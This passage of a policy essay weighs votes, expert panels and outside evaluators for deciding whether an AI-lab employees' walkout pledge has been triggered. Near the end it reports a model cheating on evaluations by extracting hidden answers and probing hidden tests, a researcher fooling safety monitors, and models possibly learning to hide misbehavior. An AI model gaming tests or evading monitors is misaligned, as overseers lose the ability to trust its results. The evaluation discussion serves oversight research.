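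The PCS results give some idea of how much people's votes depend on what the action would demand of them. The union asked each member about a strike and, on the same ballot, about milder industrial action. At the Animal and Plant Health Agency, 212 people voted for a strike and 249 for the milder action. Signatories' votes on whether a trigger has fired would probably also depend on what they would then have to do, although they shouldn't, and the effect would be larger for a pledge to resign than for a pledge to take three months away from capability work.

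In a clear case, the result could stay the same even if many signatories voted against their own belief. If 280 of the 400 believe the trigger has fired, 81 of them would have to do so to change the result. If only 220 believe it, 21 would be enough. Lab A could also win that closer vote by getting 41 loyal employees to sign up and vote "not fired".Al­lowing only people who signed before the event in question to vote can prevent this.

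A vote can be even less reliable when some voters have more weight than others. Polymarket, a website where people bet on news events, sends disputes over who has won to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, whose votes are weighted by the number of tokens they commit. In March 2025 they voted on a market of about $7 million over whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. They ruled that it had, although the two governments had not signed a deal. According to press reports, one holder had cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket conceded that the ruling went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

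Giving each signatory one vote removes the largest part of this problem, but the pressure to follow others could remain. UMA's voters lose some of their tokens if they are in the minority, so small holders have a reason to vote with a big one. Signatories might similarly copy a famous researcher or join whichever side was ahead. The scrutineer should therefore not publish a running total.

### Why requiring unanimity can make verdicts worse

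Signatories may want nearly everyone to agree before they declare that the trigger has fired, since they could lose their jobs over it. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a unanimity rule can convict more innocent defendants than a majority rule, because it changes how sensible jurors vote.

In a simple model, 12 voters each have private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and a "fired" verdict must be unanimous. The trigger is equally likely to have fired or not, and the voters consider both kinds of error equally bad. If everyone voted according to her own evidence, they would wrongly reach a "fired" verdict in only about one in two million cases where the trigger had not fired. But a voter whose evidence points to "not fired" can see that her vote makes a difference only if the other 11 all vote "fired". If they do,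 their evidence probably points to "fired", so perhaps she should vote "fired" too.

She can't always do so, because if every voter reasoned that way, a unanimous vote would reveal nothing. Write s for the probability that a voter votes "fired" despite contrary evidence. The behavior is stable when such a voter is indifferent between her two options, which happens when

(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)s]ⁿ⁻¹ = p × [(1 − p) + ps]ⁿ⁻¹.

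The left side measures how likely it is that the trigger has fired, her evidence is misleading and everyone else votes "fired". The right side measures how likely it is that the trigger has not fired, her evidence is sound and everyone else still votes "fired". With 12 voters and p at 0.7, s is about 0.82.

| Rule, with p = 0.7 | Wrong "fired" when it has not | Wrong "not fired" when it has |
|---|---|---|
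| 12 voters, 7 votes needed | 4% | 12% |
| 12 voters, all 12 needed | 21% | 48% |
| 400 voters, all 400 needed | 23% | 47% |

The unanimity rule does worse on both errors, and adding hundreds of voters doesn't help. But the model leaves out a lot, since its voters don't talk beforehand and all weigh the two errors alike. Real signatories would compare evidence, and many would vote for what they believed. Even if everyone voted honestly, though, a very high threshold would fail. In the earlier example, where each of the 400 had a 70% chance of being right, a rule requiring 300 "fired" votes would almost always miss a real trigger.

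### Turnout and time in strike ballots

Strike ballots show how employees behave when a vote could cost them pay. In Britain, a strike is lawful only if at least half of the union members entitled to vote do so. Parliament has provided for the removal of this rule, but the TUC, the federation of British unions, says no date has been set. According to Slaughter and May's *From roadmap to reality* (2026), the government must first consider the effect of electronic voting. A second rule required 40% of eligible voters in important public services to support a strike. It no longer applies to ballots that opened on or after 18 February 2026.

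The turnout rule has stopped strikes that voters overwhelmingly supported. In a 2024 PCS ballot across 171 government bodies, 83.7% of voters backed a strike, but only about a third of the bodies reached 50% turnout, according to Personnel Today's *Civil service union misses strike vote threshold in most departments*. Resident doctors in England narrowly met the threshold in early 2026, according to The Independent's *Striking NHS doctors vote to continue action for another six months* (2026). Of those who voted, 93.4% backed more strikes, but turnout was 52.54%, so only about 49% of those entitled to vote had voted for them.

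The BBC's journalists voted under the new electronic rules in November 2026, in a dispute over compulsory redundancies. They turned out in larger numbers. MediaNews' *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia* (2026) gives the results for England, Scotland, Wales and staff abroad. The last column of this table applies each ballot's level of support to the 400 signatories.

| Ballot, 2026 | Turnout | "Yes" among votes | "Yes" among all entitled | Equivalent in a group of 400 |
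|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acas, the state conciliation service | 56% | 74% | 41% | 165 |
| Animal and Plant Health Agency | 67% | 76% | 49% | 196 |
| Resident doctors in England | 53% | 93% | 49% | 196 |
| BBC journalists | 75% | 79% | 60% | 238 |

All four were comfortable victories, but none came near the 300 acceptances that the cascade calculation required. The comparison slightly understates how many signatories would act, since some union members who don't vote would still join a strike, and signatories have already promised to act, so they may be more committed than an average member. Still, the results suggest that a "yes" vote of 75% or more is a poor guide to how many people will act. The pledge's scrutineer should publish the number who voted "fired" as a share of everyone who has signed.

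Strike ballots are also slow. The journalists' union announced its ballot in late October, voting ran from 3 to 24 November, and the result came the next day. The union must then give the BBC ten days' notice, so a strike could not begin before early December, about six weeks after the announcement. The notice period used to be two weeks, according to *Employment rights reform takes effect*, by the BMA, the doctors' union. A private vote could be much faster, but British signatories who stopped work after one would lack the legal protection that an official strike ballot provides.

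Employers sometimes dispute who should have had a vote. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed the bid for recognition. A company spokesperson replied that there had been "no vote to unionise". Both statements could be true, since only union members had voted, and Steinhorn found in December that the 1,200 staff at the London office had not yet voted as a whole. A pledge's vote only has to convince the people who signed it, but they need to agree in advance on who can vote, including whether signatories who have since changed labs still can.

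### Whether people keep to decisions they made themselves

The main argument for a vote is that people are more likely to keep to a decision they helped make. A signatory who loses the vote can't complain that a stranger decided for her, and she agreed beforehand to go along with the majority.

Flu scientists once decided for themselves when to end a pledge they had made. Two research teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which raised fears of an accidental or deliberate pandemic. In January 2012, 39 researchers announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they would pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted until January 2013, when 40 scientists declared it over in another letter, saying its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. They added that scientists who had US government funding or worked in countries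 without settled rules should keep waiting.

This supports the argument up to a point. The pause lasted many months longer than the scientists had originally promised, and no outside body had to tell them when it was over. But they were deciding whether to resume work they wanted to do, so ending the pause suited them, whereas AI staff would be ruling against their own interests if they decided that the trigger had fired. The flu scientists were also a few dozen specialists who signed publicly and could settle differences by talking. They never held a ballot, so nobody knows whether an outvoted minority would have complied.

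The climate experiments in Magdeburg are less encouraging. Players had about as much say over their promises as anyone could have, but most still broke them when the danger point was uncertain.

A vote also shows how many signatories disagree. If they vote 280 to 120 that the trigger has fired, at least 20 of those who voted "not fired" must accept the verdict for 300 people to accept it. If they vote 220 to 180, at least 80 must. A signatory who will stop work only alongside 300 others could reasonably conclude from the second result that too few will join her. The scrutineer could announce the verdict without the numbers, but a nervous signatory may then assume that the vote was close. A secret ballot also weakens the sense of commitment, since someone who voted "fired" can keep working without anyone else knowing that she has contradicted herself.

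A lopsided vote can help hold the signatories together. If 340 people vote that the trigger has fired, every signatory learns at the same moment that 340 colleagues agree, which no other decider could tell them. A vote is most likely to have this effect when the evidence is public and fairly clear. If the evidence is a secret test report at Lab A, most voters will be guessing, and the result is likely to be close enough for the losing side to doubt it.

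## Naming a panel of trusted outsiders

A panel is most useful when the evidence is a secret test report, which is also when a vote works worst. The organizer would take the question to a few outsiders whom the signatories accepted when they signed. These outsiders would see the full evidence and decide whether the trigger had fired. The signatories would have no say in that decision, so they need to settle who sits on the panel, and on what terms, before any question arises.

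### Choosing the members

Five members is a reasonable number. The majority of the five experts compared with a vote earlier was right about 94% of the time. With equally good judges, a panel of three would be right about 90% of the time and a panel of nine about 98%. The gains beyond five are small, and each extra member is another person to recruit, brief and trust with secrets. A panel of three is easier to assemble, but Lab A would have to win over only two people for a majority.

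The panel needs someone with experience in machine learning who can read a test report and notice what the tests left out. Checking whether promised safeguards are running is mostly a job for a computer-security specialist. A lawyer, preferably one who has worked as an arbitrator, can decide what "using" a model means in the pledge and write reasons that don't expose whoever supplied the evidence. Someone from labor relations, such as a former mediator, would know what frightened employees are likely to question in a ruling.

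If only one of the five panel members understands machine learning, the other four will probably defer to her about the test results, and the panel will judge the results no better than she would alone. Two of the seats should therefore go to machine-learning researchers, ideally from different institutions and with different views of how near the danger is.

The organizer is the natural person to list candidates, but signatories may distrust a panel she picks alone. In American labor arbitration, the union and the employer often take turns striking names from a list until one arbitrator is left. Similarly, the organizer of a pledge could publish 14 candidates and let the first signatories at each of the three labs strike two, as long as every field kept enough people to fill its seats. A random draw within each field would then choose the five members, leaving at least three alternates.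 The pledge would list their names, so everyone who signed later would be accepting them too.

Alternates matter because experts are busy. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of being free to work on a case in a given fortnight. All five members will be free only about a third of the time, but with three alternates, at least five of the eight will be free about 94% of the time. Alternates should step in automatically, in an order fixed beforehand, so that the organizer doesn't have to choose a replacement after the rumor about Lab A breaks, when she already knows some of the facts of the case.

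### What members should disclose and sign

Each candidate should disclose any shares in an AI company or in its main investors and suppliers, and any salary, consulting fee or research grant from them in the past few years. Candidates should also disclose free access to models, close relatives who work at a lab, and any applications for jobs at one. Grants need to be traced to their original source, because a charity that pays a researcher's salary may depend on a donor who owns shares in a lab.

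Disclosure also protects the ruling. If a member's old consulting contract was on the list when the signatories signed, Lab A can't reveal the contract later to make them doubt the ruling.

Calling a panel "independent" doesn't specify which outside interests its members may have. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, according to Brookings. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists among them the head of a Microsoft lab in Kenya and a research leader at Google DeepMind. These affiliations are public and may be acceptable on a body that reviews the science, but a panel that might have to rule against Google DeepMind couldn't include one of its employees.

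Members should also agree in writing to serve for a fixed term, to keep evidence confidential, to rule by a stated deadline, and to give up their seat to an alternate if they can't meet these terms. A reluctant expert can then refuse before the pledge goes out, when a refusal does little harm. Paying the members would make the work a job rather than a favor. If all 400 signatories each put in $100, the fund could pay each of the five members $8,000 per case. The fee should be the same for either verdict, and members should get it only if they rule on time.

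### How a panel compares with a vote

The clearest advantage of a panel is secrecy. Suppose everyone who receives a confidential document has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with five readers and 98% with 400. Someone inside Lab A might reasonably give the panel a test report that she would never let the organizer circulate to the whole group.

Unlike voters, a panel can also ask for information that the report leaves out. If the report doesn't say how long the engineers spent trying to get the best performance from the model, a member can ask Lab A, and a refusal to answer is some evidence. The panel can explain its ruling as well, whereas a vote produces only a number. If the panel decides that "using" a model includes a dozen engineers trying it out, all three labs will know this next time, which is the kind of predictability that Hadfield and Weingast's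 model requires.

The main disadvantage is that the members don't bear the consequences of a wrong or late ruling. They lose no pay if 400 people stop work, so they may be too ready to rule that the trigger has fired. More likely, they will be slow to rule at all. A ruling takes days of reading and is sure to anger somebody, and a member who is traveling or waiting for one more document can easily put it off. The signatories cannot make her hurry, and each week of delay matters if Lab A's model is dangerous.

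A panel's ruling is also weaker evidence of what the signatories will do. Even a unanimous ruling shows only what five outsiders think, so the organizer would still have to count how many signatories accept it.

### The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on

One panel was supposed to rule on whether an AI company's technology had reached a certain level, which is the sort of question a pledge might raise. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had long depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), collects the changing versions of this condition. It quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports later revealed that a private 2023 agreement instead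 used a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profits.

In the version that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies would also stop sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision.

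Under this arrangement, OpenAI stood to gain from a "yes" and Microsoft, on the whole, stood to lose from one, so each had a reason to block panelists who favored the other. A pledge lacks this protection against a biased panel. Lab A would have no part in choosing the signatories' panel, so it could tell its staff that the signatories had hand-picked the judges.

The panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, the panel would have had nothing to verify. A pledge's panel should be able to take up a case whenever a set number of signatories ask it to, even if the lab has declared nothing.

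The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the two companies hadn't announced who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. In February 2026 the companies jointly said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended deal in which its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

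OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the panel. Willison took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) went further and stated that the panel no longer exists. That is very probably right, but it rests on journalists' reading of the deal, because the companies have not published the contract.

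The panel lasted six months on paper and never ruled on anything. According to The Decoder, the immediate reason for the new talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. The panel's competence and honesty had nothing to do with its end. The people who create a panel can usually abolish it when it gets in their way, so a pledge should make this difficult. For example, it could require three-quarters of the signatories to approve any change to the panel and forbid changes while a case is open.

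### The World Health Organization's emergency committees

The World Health Organization (WHO) has much more experience of asking outside experts whether an event has met a threshold. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". He first convenes a committee of experts from outside the WHO's staff to advise him, but he makes the decision.

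The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020 and split almost evenly over whether the outbreak was an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked it to meet again the next day, but several members still thought it was too early to declare one, and he didn't. When the committee reconvened on 30 January, it agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and he declared an emergency that day. In the week between, confirmed cases in China had risen from 557 to 7,711, although some of the increase came from wider testing. An independent panel that reviewed the world's response in 2021 concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting.

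The committee relied largely on what the Chinese authorities chose to present. The regulations also let the affected country nominate at least one member. A pledge's panel would depend on Lab A in a similar way, and the most likely effect is that unsure members would ask for more time, as they did in January 2020. Some committee members also disliked having only two possible answers, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. An intermediate answer would be a mistake for a pledge, since "partly fired" would leave signatories in the same doubt as "probably fired".

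It is hard to know how much harm that week's delay did. Many governments did little for weeks after the declaration, which suggests that an earlier declaration might have changed less than its supporters hope. A pledge could disappoint in the same way if its panel ruled promptly but the signatories kept working.

In 2022 the WHO faced a split committee again, this time over mpox, a viral disease then spreading in dozens of countries where it had been rare. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again in July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, when countries had reported more than 16,000 cases. He was the first Director-General to do so without the committee's support.

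The split had little effect on the verdict's standing, because everyone knew in advance that the Director-General had the last word. Even governments that disliked his decision knew which ruling to follow. A pledge could copy this by having the panel advise and its chair decide. That would prevent deadlock, but Lab A would need to influence only one person, and signatories who disliked the verdict could quote the chair's own colleagues against it. If nine of 15 experts had advised "no", some of the 400 would surely use this as a reason to keep working. A panel chair would also lack the kind of treaty that backed the Director-General's decision.

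### Committees whose members have money at stake

Finance has a panel system whose judges openly have an interest in the result. A credit default swap is a contract that pays its buyer if a borrower, such as a company or a government, fails to honor its debts. The buyer and seller have opposing interests in whether such a failure, called a "credit event", has happened, so someone has to rule on it. Regional Determinations Committees have made these rulings since 2009. The industry created them through its trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association.

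A full committee has 15 voting members, ten of them banks that deal in the swaps and five of them investment firms. Members are allowed to hold the contracts they rule on, so they can gain or lose money from a vote. The industry accepts this partly because few outsiders understand the contracts well enough to judge them quickly.

Several rules limit the damage. A ruling that a credit event has occurred needs 12 of the 15 votes (80%), so the ten banks can't pass one without at least two of the investors. The committee also publishes how each firm voted. If neither side reaches 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers, who consider arguments for both answers. If at least 60% of the committee supported an answer, it stands unless all three reviewers reject it. If neither answer had that much support, two of the three reviewers can decide.

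The committees have settled most questions with little or no dissent, and cases have rarely gone to the reviewers. In their most famous case, the European committee ruled unanimously on 1 March 2012 that no credit event had yet occurred in Greece, although investors were about to take heavy losses in a restructuring of the country's debt. Critics wondered whether the swaps were worth anything. On 9 March, after Greece had used a legal clause to force the remaining bondholders into the deal, the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred.

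Both rulings may have been correct, because the contracts depended on compulsion and there had been none on 1 March. This is a useful precedent for a pledge. Suppose Lab A's engineers have tested a dangerous model but not yet used it in their work. The panel should be able to rule "not fired" one Monday and "fired" the next if the engineers have started using it by then, so the pledge must let signatories bring the same question back when the facts change.

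This record doesn't show that conflicts of interest are harmless. The members often have opposing financial interests, they know they will need each other's cooperation in later cases, and an obviously crooked ruling would damage a market they all profit from. A pledge's panel may rule only once, and if three of its five members have ties to Lab A, nobody on the other side has similar ties to balance them. Outside review is easier to copy than these restraints. The pledge could name a reviewer to settle the matter if the panel can't, which would be useful because even five good judges will often disagree.

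### A poll that never took place

Unlike the banks, most people who might serve on a pledge's panel would have no financial reason to turn up. An episode from February 2026 shows what can happen without such a reason. It involved the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit that the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped to found. IASEAI has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that joined it. The account comes from Alexander Turner, a research scientist who later left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract. He published a version of it in Transformer, an online publication about AI.

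On 25 February IASEAI was holding its conference in Paris. The Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to drop its limits on military uses of its AI, and Turner wanted prominent scientists to object. Turner says Russell agreed to help. At the closing session, Russell told the audience that if there was time, the society would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic's right to refuse. Its interim executive director, Mark Nitzberg, encouraged non-members to join, and Turner paid $75 to join.

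The plan was sensible in theory. Turner writes that the poll was to close on Thursday night. If two-thirds of the members were in favor, Russell would sign a statement for the society. If not, he would sign one in his own name and invite others to add theirs.

On Thursday Turner couldn't find the poll, and Nitzberg told him the society would have to act after Friday's deadline. On Friday Turner learned that neither Russell nor the society would make a statement. The poll never took place, although the dispute went on for weeks and Google didn't sign its own deal until late April. Turner got his membership fee back when he asked for it.

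This account comes from one participant, who was angry about the outcome. He summarizes private conversations rather than quoting them, so readers can't check his version, and the society's side appears only through him. He reports that Nitzberg gave him several reasons, including that there wasn't enough time and that Anthropic had already announced it wouldn't give way. Lack of time is a reasonable explanation for Friday, since Russell had said publicly that the poll depended on having time, but it doesn't explain the weeks that followed. Still, a young organization may have had good reasons to avoid a fight with the US government and not wanted to share them with a new member.

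IASEAI had not promised to decide anything for Turner or for Google's staff, so he had no way to hold it to the plan. A pledge's panel would at least have signed a letter of consent, but that is also only a promise, and the members might face the same pressure not to act, especially if a ruling would offend a government as well as a lab. Turner also asked Yoshua Bengio, another eminent AI scientist, for a statement, and Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. A retired judge or a less famous professor with more free time may be a better choice than the widely respected figures organizers will be tempted to pick, provided the signatories accept her.

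### Reputation, access and friendship

A panel member can have a stake in the verdict even if she owns no shares and takes no money from any lab. Someone who has warned for years that AI companies are reckless may be embarrassed in front of her admirers if she rules "not fired", while a known moderate may worry that ruling "fired" will make her look like an alarmist. Disclosure helps a little, because signatories can read what a panel member has written and pair her with someone whose reputation creates the opposite incentive.

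Access to models and to the people who build them can also compromise a member. A researcher who studies advanced models may need a lab's permission to test them before release, and could lose it by ruling against the lab. But a panel with no access would struggle to establish the facts. OpenAI's safety committee has plenty of access. According to Fortune (2025), it can request that OpenAI delay a model's release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to attend all of the for-profit company's board meetings. The other three members also sit on OpenAI's board. The committee's members probably know far more about the company's models than any outside panel would, but few signatories at a rival lab would accept a verdict on OpenAI from its own directors.

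Friendship is the hardest problem to deal with. AI research is a small field in which professors have former students at every lab and old colleagues run competing ones. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, he explains why he gave up on negotiating a formal safety structure with Google and tried to build trust instead. One benefit he describes is getting to know the people at the company and having successes together. Such ties can make an adviser more effective, but also reluctant to tell 400 people to walk out on her friends.

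A candidate can disclose that she supervised Lab A's chief scientist, but almost every qualified candidate will have a similar tie, so the signatories can't reject everyone who has one. She also can't disclose a job that Lab A hasn't offered her yet, so panel members could promise not to work for any of the labs, or take money from them, for two years after a verdict. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, but breaking it would be public and embarrassing.

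The best the organizer can do about panelists' friendships with lab employees is to spread them across labs. Someone with no friends at any lab has probably never worked closely with an advanced model, and a panel of only such people would struggle to understand Lab A's test report. If one of the machine-learning members is close to people at Lab A, the other's friends should be elsewhere, and the lawyer and the mediator should come from outside the field.

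## Relying on external evaluators and government safety institutes

External evaluators already employ people who test advanced models, and in autumn 2026 a few evaluators got access inside the labs. An organizer who recruits a panel has to assemble it from scratch and then persuade somebody to show it Lab A's test results. A pledge could use an evaluator in two ways. The signatories could ask it to decide whether the trigger has fired. Or the pledge could cite whatever the evaluator publishes, with a clause such as "the trigger has fired if METR states publicly that a lab's model has reached that lab's highest danger threshold". METR wouldn't have to agree to this, or even know about the pledge.

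### Why an evaluator would probably refuse to rule

No pledge with an event trigger is public, so no evaluator has had to respond publicly to a request to judge whether a trigger has fired. But the way these bodies describe their work suggests that most would decline.

One reason is that ruling on a pledge is outside their mandate. METR (2026) warned readers of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. An organization that disclaims oversight is unlikely to want to tell 400 people to stop work. A safety institute would find that even harder. When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator and would not certify any system as safe. A civil servant who announced that a private company's staff were obliged to walk out would also be taking part in a labor dispute, which few ministers would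 allow.

Evaluators also want both companies and the public to see them as neutral. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free access to models. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. That rule would presumably stop the 400 signatories from paying METR a fee, though they could pay a panel.

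An evaluator's strongest reason to refuse to rule is probably that it could lose access to Lab A, which lets evaluators in voluntarily. If their findings could trigger a mass walkout within a week, the lab's lawyers would want to narrow what they see or end the arrangement. An evaluator could reasonably decide that one pledge isn't worth losing access that helps it inform everyone else. If it did rule, and found that the trigger had not fired, some signatories would suspect it of protecting that access.

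A former evaluator would be easier to recruit to the panel because she would have no access to lose, although she would still have to keep her old employer's secrets and might hope to return to the field.

### What a pledge gives up by citing published reports

If the pledge merely cites an evaluator, nobody has to consent, but the signatories have no say over when the evaluator publishes or what it writes.

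The delays can be long. METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, and its review of the same section of the August report on 5 November. Each came at least nine weeks after the end of the month in the report's title. In the running example, the stoppage lasts only three months, so Lab A could use a dangerous model for most of that time before such a review appeared.

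Pre-release evaluations of a finished model may appear sooner, but they often don't examine what the trigger covers. The trigger in the example concerns a model that engineers already use inside Lab A. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise during internal use, long before release. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Testers who see only the finished model can't check whether monitoring covered every internal use of it.

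The organizer also can't make anyone examine Lab A. METR has tested some models, including several from DeepSeek, without their developers' involvement, but only after release. If Lab A doesn't release its new model or give outside evaluators access to it, there may never be a report to cite.

The wording of an evaluator's opinion is just as hard to control. METR sometimes comments on whether a model meets a company's own danger threshold, as when it wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. An opinion that a model did meet the threshold might be much less definite. If METR wrote only that a model "may well" have reached it, the signatories would need someone to decide whether that statement fired the trigger.

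Evaluators can at least establish facts that signatories can't. For the February risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. It tries to mark the conclusions that depend on such evidence. Evaluators can also test whether a safeguard works. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described an exercise in which one of its researchers played an AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

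Suppose Lab A has the monitors it promised, but an outsider can beat them in three weeks. Whether Lab A is then using the model "without the safeguards it promised" depends on the pledge's text. METR has no special skill in reading that text, so someone else would still have to decide.

### Why silence from an evaluator proves little

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions alone. METR says their review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

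There is no sign that OpenAI used this right, but having it makes an evaluator's silence ambiguous to a pledge's signatories. Suppose signatories believe there is a 20% chance that Lab A has crossed the line, and an evaluator would detect 80% of real crossings and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator can publish freely and reports nothing alarming, the signatories' estimate should fall to about 5%. If Lab A would block half of all alarming findings, the same silence should lower it only to about 13%.

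A pledge that relies on published reports will miss more cases where the trigger has fired if the company can block those reports. The pledge could reduce this problem by counting a report as evidence that the trigger has not fired only if the evaluator was free to publish the opposite conclusion. The evaluator would have to disclose the terms it worked under, as METR did.

### A measurement that gives no verdict

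A number looks like a good way to avoid arguments over wording. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t is

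P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Suppose a pledge's trigger fires when METR puts a model's time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is a real test case for such a clause. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

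METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that choice.

| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Trigger at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not fired |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fired |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fired |

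If β is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the one model METR had tested would complete a 24-hour task about 32% of the time on the first estimate, 75% on the second and at least 92% on the third.

None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

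The pledge could specify METR's standard method, in which case the trigger would not have fired. But the interval around the method's estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the true value could easily be above 24. The method also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so the trigger could be least likely to fire for the models that misbehave most.

METR said that it did not consider any of the three numbers robust. An honest decider would have to call the measurement inconclusive, and the pledge would need to specify what happens in that case. It would also have to fix the version of the test, because METR revises its tasks and methods. OpenAI notes that changing the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work can also change the result, so it recommends that evaluation reports specify what claim the setup was meant to test.

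METR still assessed the danger, using other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Under a pledge that cited METR's overall judgment, it would have been possible to say that the trigger had not fired. Under a pledge that cited the number, it would have been impossible to say either way. Citing the judgment seems better, even though METR based it partly on evidence that OpenAI supplied.

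A trigger based on a count of bad incidents would be no safer than one based on a time horizon. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behavior too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A trigger that fires after ten reported incidents could therefore punish a company for good monitoring and miss a model that hides what it does. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release can't determine whether a model is misbehaving less or hiding it better, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

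### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a time with some of the tools its staff use. Negotiations over the terms were difficult. According to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

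Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

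OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could work against their developers undetected. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

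In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fall short of what OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The most detailed public terms are those for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI.

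| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not pre-approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavorable |
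| Disputed redactions | METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Known limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No access to internal Slack messages |

Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But if an engineer told Apollo that her team had been using a model without one of the promised safeguards, Apollo might report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a point, and a pledge's 400 signatories would have to guess what it was.

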